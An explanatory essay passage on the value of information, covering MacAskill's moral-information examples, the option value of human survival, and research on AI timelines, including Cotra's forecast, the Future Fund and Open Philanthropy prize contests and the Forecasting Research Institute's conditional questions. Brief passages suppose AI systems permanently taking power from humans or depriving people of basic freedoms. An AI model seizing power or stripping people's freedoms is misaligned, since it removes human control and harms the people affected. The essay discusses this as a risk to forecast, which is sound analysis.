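A reason for doubt is that nobody can run a trial comparing pandemic prevention with better conditions for hens. Researchers rely on forecasts, rough models and judgement, and they seldom find out whether they were right. As with the career tests, unreliable research can be worth nothing. In this example, research has to be more than about 62% accurate to be worth anything, and it is hard to tell whether a report comparing two causes is that accurate. A funder might do better to pay for answers to narrower factual questions that would change the ranking, such as whether companies keep their promises to stop using cages.

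### Paying to find out what matters

Some disagreements about causes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Two people might agree on how many chickens a campaign would help but not on how much chickens matter. In *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes valuing "moral information" the same way as any other information. He uses the term for anything that should change a person's moral beliefs, whether an argument, an experience or an intuition.

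In his simplest example, the head of a foundation can spend $2.25 billion either on saving 1.5 million people from malaria or on keeping a billion chickens out of factory farms. She is 99% sure that helping chickens has no value, and gives 1% credence to the view that sparing one chicken is worth a tenth as much as saving a person. On average, the chicken campaign is worth as much as saving 1 million people, so she should choose the malaria work.

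Perfect information would probably confirm that choice. But there is a 1% chance she would learn that the chicken campaign is worth 100 million lives, 98.5 million more than the malaria work. The information is therefore worth 985,000 lives, or nearly $1.5 billion at $1,500 a life. If the money had to come from the same budget, she could spend up to about 40% of it on finding the answer. (MacAskill rounds down and gets $1.4 billion and 38%.) He points out that philanthropists and governments typically spend almost nothing on such research.

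No amount of study would make her certain. The next table extends his example to an investigation that sometimes gives the wrong answer and is equally reliable whichever view is true.

| Chance that the investigation is right | Value in lives saved | Most worth spending from a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 985,000 | 40% |
| 90% | 738,000 | 33% |
| 75% | 367,500 | 20% |
| 60% | 0 | 0% |

The result also depends on the 1% credence, which MacAskill invented. If her credence were 0.1%, even perfect information would justify spending only about 6% of the budget.

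MacAskill also imagines a student called Sophie, who could work for a charity and save 100 lives in poor countries, or become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30% each. She is 95% confident that helping her family matters 100 times as much as helping strangers, and gives 5% credence to the view that they matter equally. If saving a stranger is worth 1 unit on the first view, the charity career is worth 100 units and the legal career 660. On the second view, saving a stranger is worth 100 units, so the charity career is worth 10,000 and the legal career is still worth 660. The legal career therefore has the higher expected value, at 660 units against 595. Learning which view is right has a 5% chance of moving her to the charity career, a gain of 9,340 units, so it is worth 467 units in expectation. If studying ethics would settle the matter, she could spend more than 16 of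 her 40 working years on it and still expect to do more good than by going straight into law.

MacAskill doesn't conclude that Sophie should study for 16 years. She might learn most of what she needs in a few years, and people often do the most good late in their careers, so each year she delays starting work loses more good than an average working year would produce. But he thinks studying ethics could plausibly lead someone to do ten times as much good. In that case, spending half a working life on it would be worthwhile, even if 80% of a career's value normally comes in its second half.

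Both calculations put different moral views on a common scale. In Sophie's case, MacAskill holds the value of helping a relative fixed, so the impartial view implies that strangers matter 100 times more than she thought. She could instead hold the value of helping strangers fixed, so that the impartial view implies that her relatives matter 100 times less. Each view would still rank the careers as before, but much less would be at stake if the impartial view were right. Learning which view is right would then be worth about 4.7 units and justify about three and a half months of study.

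The formula doesn't determine which scale to use. MacAskill argues that some moral theories share a real common scale. For those that don't, he proposes adjusting the scales so that each theory's verdicts vary by the same amount across the options. Reporting a single figure for the value of moral information requires choosing a scale.

### Does studying ethics change minds for the better?

MacAskill's evidence that studying ethics can change people's moral views includes his own case. Philosophical arguments took him from a very high credence that eating factory-farmed animals is permissible to a very high credence that it is seriously wrong. He suggests that people who have studied ethics could estimate the value of further study from how many months they spent, how often they changed their minds, and how much their decisions improved.

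The last of these is hard to measure, because people judge the improvement by the views they ended up with. Good's theorem also offers no assurance to someone who expects to follow whichever philosopher argues most cleverly. MacAskill says Locke influenced the American Revolution, Mill the women's suffrage movement, Marx the rise of socialism and Singer the animal rights movement. These examples show that philosophy can have a large influence, but few people would count all four as progress. He accepts that a philosopher who spreads seductive but poor arguments could do great harm.

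Readers who doubt that there are moral facts might dismiss this exercise. MacAskill replies that it requires only that moral claims can be true or false and that people can have better or worse evidence about them. On some views, the moral truth for a person is whatever they would want after full reflection. They would then have a good chance of finding it, although their answer may be of little use to anyone else.

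Moral arguments sometimes change credences a great deal, but there is little independent evidence of how often the change is in the right direction. A few weeks of reading before choosing a career or a cause seems worthwhile, because it takes so little time. A plan to spend 40% of a foundation's budget on ethics would need evidence, which nobody has, that these arguments are reliable.

### Survival as a way of keeping options open

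People can also leave a moral question to their successors. Askell describes a donor, Carla, who gives to a charity that protects humanity from extinction to give people more time to work out which causes are best. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argued in 2013 that if people are deeply unsure about their ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it.

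The formal idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied irreversible decisions, such as developing a wilderness, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that an owner could clear for farming. Keeping it for good is worth 320 if it turns out to hold something very valuable, such as useful genes, and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140.

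If the two possibilities are equally likely (an invented figure), committing to keep the forest forever is worth 190. Waiting to find out, and clearing it only if it holds nothing special, is worth 230. The chance to learn therefore adds 40, Arrow and Fisher's option value, to the value of leaving the forest standing. But if clearing the forest at once were worth 200, learning would add only 30 to the value of the owner's whole decision, because the owner could get 200 without it. *Information and the concept of option value* proves that the two quantities are distinct but that one bounds the other. Both are zero if the owner would learn nothing by waiting.

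MacAskill applies the idea to human extinction. He imagines someone with 80% credence that creating new people is bad and 20% credence that it is good to the same degree. If humanity survives for two million years, as a typical mammal species does, about 200 trillion people are still to come. On those credences, extinction now looks better than survival. But if 300 years of research would settle the question, humanity could wait for the answer, creating 30 billion people in the meantime. It could then stop if new lives are bad, or go on to create the rest of the 200 trillion if they are good. Counting each life as one unit, waiting does 24 billion units of harm and 40 trillion units of good in expectation.

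This assumes that people who discovered that new lives are bad would stop creating them. In MacAskill's example, survival is the better option only if the chance that they would stop is at least about 75%.

A simpler example, again with invented numbers, shows how much depends on later people. Suppose the future is worth +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, and extinction is worth 0. Averting a bad future, by ending it or in some other way, also brings its value to 0.

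| What later people would do | Value of survival |
|---|---|
| Never avert the bad future | 20 |
| Avert it one time in ten | 24 |
| Always avert it | 60 |
| Avert it one time in ten, but also end the good future by mistake one time in ten | 18 |

In the last row, the option makes survival less valuable. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because other people will interpret the information and act on it, perhaps centuries later and with different values. In *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, Rozendal (2019) calls the option value of survival "neither clearly positive, nor big".

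### The futures that most need correcting

Critics think the second row is closer to the truth than the third. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that people in a terrible future are unlikely to have the power or the motivation to end it. If they could reflect carefully and coordinate well enough to do so, the future would probably not have become so terrible. Option value depends on the share of bad futures that wise and altruistic people would control, which might be one in ten or much less, even if they controlled half of all possible futures.

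The post collects earlier versions of the objection. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz think that reducing extinction risk is good on balance, but they consider its option value small because they expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents. Lukas Gloor expects most future suffering to come from events that accidentally pass a point of no return. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if people settle space before reflecting together, the distances between settlements could make it very hard to coordinate later. AI systems that permanently took power from humans could also cause vast suffering.

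Gloor nevertheless thinks that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important. Some risks of great suffering would remain even after long reflection, and later generations will know more about the world and might see those risks differently. One commenter on the post was less hopeful even about futures in which humans reflect carefully, because many people endorse harsh retribution or would accept terrible risks for great gains. The commenter trusted the argument most when the same person would keep the option open and later use it.

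In the illustration, survival is worth 20 even if later people never avert the bad future, so none of this makes extinction desirable. It does remove most of the extra 40 that the option would add if they always averted it. However, Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, observes that trying to secure a long and happy future also makes a long and miserable one more likely. With these numbers, each extra percentage point of survival adds 0.6 points to the chance of the good future and 0.4 to the chance of the bad one, before any correction.

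MacAskill's view of moral progress has become more cautious. In 2014 he expected people to progress morally over the next few centuries because they had done so in the past. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, calls past progress at best a weak reason to expect most people to reach accurate moral views and act on them. People tend to see history as progress because it produced the values they judge it by. Many past improvements also came about because mistreated groups demanded them, but chickens, for example, can't demand better treatment. People who agree today about health and wealth, which help with almost any goal, might disagree more once they have plenty of both. AI advisers could help people reason better, but those with different starting points might still reach different conclusions.

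According to the essay, partial agreement combined with trade between groups that value different things is more promising. MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it might be, up from an earlier estimate of below 1%. The option value argument requires only that later people recognise a bad future and avert it, not that they reach a future close to the best possible one. But they must still be free to change course. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that values and institutions could become fixed this century and shape civilisation indefinitely, which would remove that option even if humanity survived.

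The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Someone who wants to leave moral questions to later generations therefore has to protect those generations' ability to act on the answers as well as their existence. In the illustration, suppose survival is already very likely and later people would have a 10% chance of averting the bad future. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point then adds 0.24 to the value of the future, while raising the chance that later people would avert the bad future by one percentage point adds about 0.4. Which one a donor should fund depends on what each costs.

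## Does the value of information justify research on AI timelines?

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will reach some high level of capability. Most are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work for no more than it costs to pay a person. Effective altruists have put a lot of money and effort into forecasting when AGI will arrive. They usually argue that the date affects what people who worry about AI should do now.

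### Decisions that depend on the date

A foundation that expects AGI within five years has reason to spend its money quickly, while it can still influence how companies build AGI. If it expects AGI in 30 years, it can invest the money and wait until researchers understand the problem better. The expected date also affects which research to fund. Work on making today's systems safer can help quickly, while a new theory of how AI systems reason might take decades to become useful.

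Individuals must choose between training and starting work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student could start AI safety work now and do 1 unit of good a year until AGI arrives, or train for four years and then do 1.5 units a year. Training is better if AGI is more than 12 years away. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in 6 or 20 years, starting now is worth 13 units on average and training is worth 13.5. A student who knew the date would average 15, so the information is worth 1.5 units. If the two possible dates were 15 and 30 years away, the student should train in both cases, so knowing the date would be worth nothing.

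The next example, also invented, concerns a funder choosing between research portfolios.

| Portfolio | AGI comes soon | AGI comes late | Average if "soon" is 50% likely | Average if "soon" is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Slow | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Mixed | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

A funder who knew when AGI would arrive would always get a payoff of 10. If only the fast and slow portfolios are available, perfect information is worth 3.5 to a funder at even odds, but only 0.8 to one who is already 90% sure that AGI will come soon. Adding the mixed portfolio lowers its value at even odds to 2.5.

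The mixed portfolio also makes weak forecasts useless. It is the best choice whenever the funder's credence in "soon" is between about 36% and 69%, so a forecast that moves her from 50% to 60% doesn't change her choice. If she starts at even odds, a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whichever date is true, is worth 1, while a forecast that is right less than about 64% of the time is worth nothing.

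### Open Philanthropy's 2020 forecast

The best-known timelines forecast of the early 2020s came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) put its wealth at $20 billion, probably the majority of the money in AI safety, so the answer mattered a lot to it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain. She also estimated how fast the computation available to AI developers was growing, adjusting for improvements in algorithms. Her median date was around 2053. In 2023 Tom Davidson updated the model to account for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median to 2043.

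Both dates now look late. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), traces most of the error to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The actual improvement was about 200%. Together with some smaller errors, this meant that effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, so a millionfold increase takes about six years rather than about 11. Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with the newer figures.

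Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She took her estimate mainly from one paper on image recognition. Hubbard's complaint that businesses measure the wrong variables most carefully seems to apply here too. Calculating the value of information for each part of the model might have shown where another month of research would help most. But the model used single values for rates like this one, as the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out, so it understated how uncertain they were.

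Overconfidence of this kind also makes further research look less valuable. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance that AGI would arrive by the median date forecast at the time of Alexander's review. In the portfolio example, a funder with 10% credence in "soon" would value perfect information at 0.7. If the evidence supported even odds, that information would be worth 2.5, or 3.5 without the mixed portfolio.

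### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered to pay anyone who could change its views about AI. It said that better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. The main terms were:

| Claim | The fund's credence | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
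| AGI will arrive by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |

The prizes were small compared with the budget at stake. If a new credence led the fund to redirect $200 million (an invented figure), a $500,000 prize would pay for itself as long as that money did 0.25% more good. The fund would owe the large prizes only if somebody succeeded, although it promised at least $195,000 in smaller ones. Entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake, so the fund arranged for a panel of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) to make additional awards.

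However, the fund was paying for changes in belief, which don't always change a decision. Suppose it had faced the three portfolios above, with "soon" meaning by 2043. At a credence of 20%, it should choose the slow portfolio. An essay that lowered the fund's credence to 10% would win $500,000 without changing that choice. Raising the credence to 45% would switch the fund to the mixed portfolio, a gain of 0.65. The fund set high thresholds because large changes would have clearer consequences for its work, but its announcement didn't specify what it would fund at each threshold.

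FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest ended, and the fund's staff resigned. Nick Beckstead, who had announced the prizes, wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay them.

Open Philanthropy (2023) then ran a smaller contest, with $225,000 for six essays on the chance of AGI by 2043 or the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. Two thirds of the marks were for changing a judge's beliefs and one third for clarifying the concepts. The judges' credences in AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. In the portfolio example, judges at opposite ends of that range would choose different portfolios, so evidence that resolved their disagreement could be valuable.

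The contest drew 135 submissions, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023). Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize for arguing that financial markets don't expect AGI within 30 years. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for an existential-risk tournament that Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the foundation's views on AI.

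In the announcement, Schukraft names no grant that changed as a result of the contest. When readers asked how much the winning essays had moved the judges, a staff member replied that collectively the essays hadn't moved them much. Information can be worth buying even if it confirms the original plan, so the contest wasn't necessarily a mistake, but the case for such contests then rests on what they might have changed.

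### Scoring questions by how much they would change beliefs

Forecasting particular events might be more useful than forecasting the date of AGI. To find out which events, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Conditional Trees*, 2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate a lot and were at least 10% likely. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight forecasters, nearly all official superforecasters, estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their estimate of extinction risk if it did or didn't happen.

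The researchers call their score "value of information", but it measures the expected change in a belief. If a person's credence in extinction moves from p to q, the size of the change (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

They average D over the possible answers to a question, weighting by probability, and divide by the score of a question that would settle the matter completely. The result is the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. These are some of the highest-scoring questions from the interviews and from two popular forecasting platforms:

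| Question | Source | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems deprive many people of money, votes, movement or other basic freedoms? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| How much revenue does deep learning earn? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Does a developer solve the alignment of superhuman AI? | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Does AI pass a demanding Turing test? | Platforms | 0.27% |
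| Do machines match human intelligence? | Platforms | 0.14% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions scored nine times as high on average (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they scored eleven times as high, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

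The low score for machines matching human intelligence suggests that timelines mattered little to these forecasters' views of extinction risk. They were relatively sceptical of that risk, though, and the experts cared more about AI capabilities and whether developers had aligned their systems. Timelines could also affect when to spend money without affecting the risk of extinction.

A question can score high without being useful for a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder puts the risk of extinction at 10% and would change her grants only if her estimate rose above 40%. The answer to question A has a 20% chance of raising her estimate to 30% and otherwise lowers it to 5%. The answer to question B has a 1% chance of raising it to 60% and otherwise lowers it to about 9.5%. A scores about 14% and B about 2.4%, but only the answer to B could change her grants, so A has no value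 for her decision.

The link between an event and extinction also needn't be causal. On average, the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems took basic freedoms from many people by 2030. One reader was surprised, because such a warning might lead governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. In another of its studies, a similar group expected that warnings in which AI killed many people would reduce the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave. A funder deciding how to prepare for warnings would need to know what the response would be.

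These were also snap judgements, made in a minute or less per question, and people may not revise their beliefs as they expect to. The institute suggests checking this when the questions begin to resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened ten of the questions to the public. The method took a lot of labour, which AI might reduce. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

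### How good are the forecasts?

The institute also runs a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, described in *Introducing LEAP*. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of progress.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
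|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

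Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

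Errors like these reduce the value of a forecast, but a funder can correct for a bias she knows about. Suppose a panel's dates are always ten years too late, so that it forecasts 2040 when AGI will arrive in 2030, and 2055 when it will arrive in 2045. A funder who counts anything before 2035 as "soon" and trusts the panel's dates would always choose the slow portfolio. If arrival in 2030 and 2045 were equally likely, she would average 6.5, less than the 7.5 she could get by ignoring the panel and choosing the mixed portfolio. If she knew about the bias, she could subtract ten years and get 10 every time. She couldn't do this if the errors were equally large but unpredictable in direction.

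Todd found two causes of his bias. He had expected progress to slow partway back to its pre-2024 pace, and he had underestimated how quickly benchmark scores rise once they leave the bottom of the scale. He says that he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. But forecasters can know about this bias and still correct it too little. In early March, Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts from mid-January already looked much too conservative.

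The bias also varies between benchmarks and between forecasts. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts in the same survey were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on a software one. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, was too fast on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. Adjusting every forecast toward faster progress by the same amount would therefore make some of them less accurate.

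Todd mostly scored forecasts of short-term measures such as test results and revenue. His results are good evidence that many people expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but estimating a date for AGI from test scores requires further assumptions. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### Would an answer change anyone's plans?

Critics of timelines research can argue that the same actions are best whichever plausible date is right. When the Future Fund announced its prizes, someone working in the field objected that the world would need solutions to AI risk even if the probabilities rose or fell a lot. The objection is a good reason to start safety work without waiting for a precise forecast, but it is less convincing for decisions about how fast to spend or how long to train. In February 2026 Alexander described most current forecasts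 as falling between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The student in the earlier example should start work immediately if AGI will arrive in 2028, but train first if it will arrive in 2045.

Another objection is that people debate AI timelines without having a decision in mind. In "Privileging the Question", a 2013 post on LessWrong, Qiaochu Yuan warned against giving a question attention just because other people have raised it. Two people could spend an evening arguing over whether AGI will arrive in 2032 or 2036 when neither would do anything differently whichever answer was right. The funders' contests were better because large budgets were at stake, but they would have been better still if the funders had listed the grants that depended on each answer.

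Published forecasts might also change what AI developers do. A company that reads that AGI is near might hurry to beat its rivals, and free information could leave everyone worse off, as in the game between Ann and Bob. The Future Fund guarded against a narrower danger by refusing to reward analyses that would do more harm than good if published, and by asking entrants not to post concrete plans for building AGI. A funder that keeps its forecasts private loses the outside criticism that both contests were meant to attract. Company leaders already publish aggressive forecasts, so one more from a foundation may not add much pressure.

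Alexander defends forecasting by arguing that uncertainty is no reason to assume there is plenty of time, since AGI could come earlier or later than a flawed forecast suggests. He recommends that people who would otherwise know almost nothing update slightly on such forecasts. That is sensible, but a small update is useful only to someone close to changing their plans.

David Manheim, who wrote his dissertation on the value of information and has a post in LessWrong's collection on it, thinks the idea should guide almost every important decision, but that nearly everyone will be happier if they never use its formal methods. He suggests spending five seconds on whether more information would help, and getting whatever is cheap and easy to find. If the choice is still unclear, he suggests spending five minutes asking what the decision is, which unknowns matter to it, whether knowing more would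 change it, how to find out, and whether finding out is worth it. For a big decision such as a career, he would spend up to about 5% of what is at stake.

Manheim makes an exception for decisions worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, where detailed analysis can pay for itself. Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund were making decisions of that size. The student only needs to judge whether AGI is likely to be more or less than 12 years away, and spending an afternoon reading a few published forecasts is probably enough.
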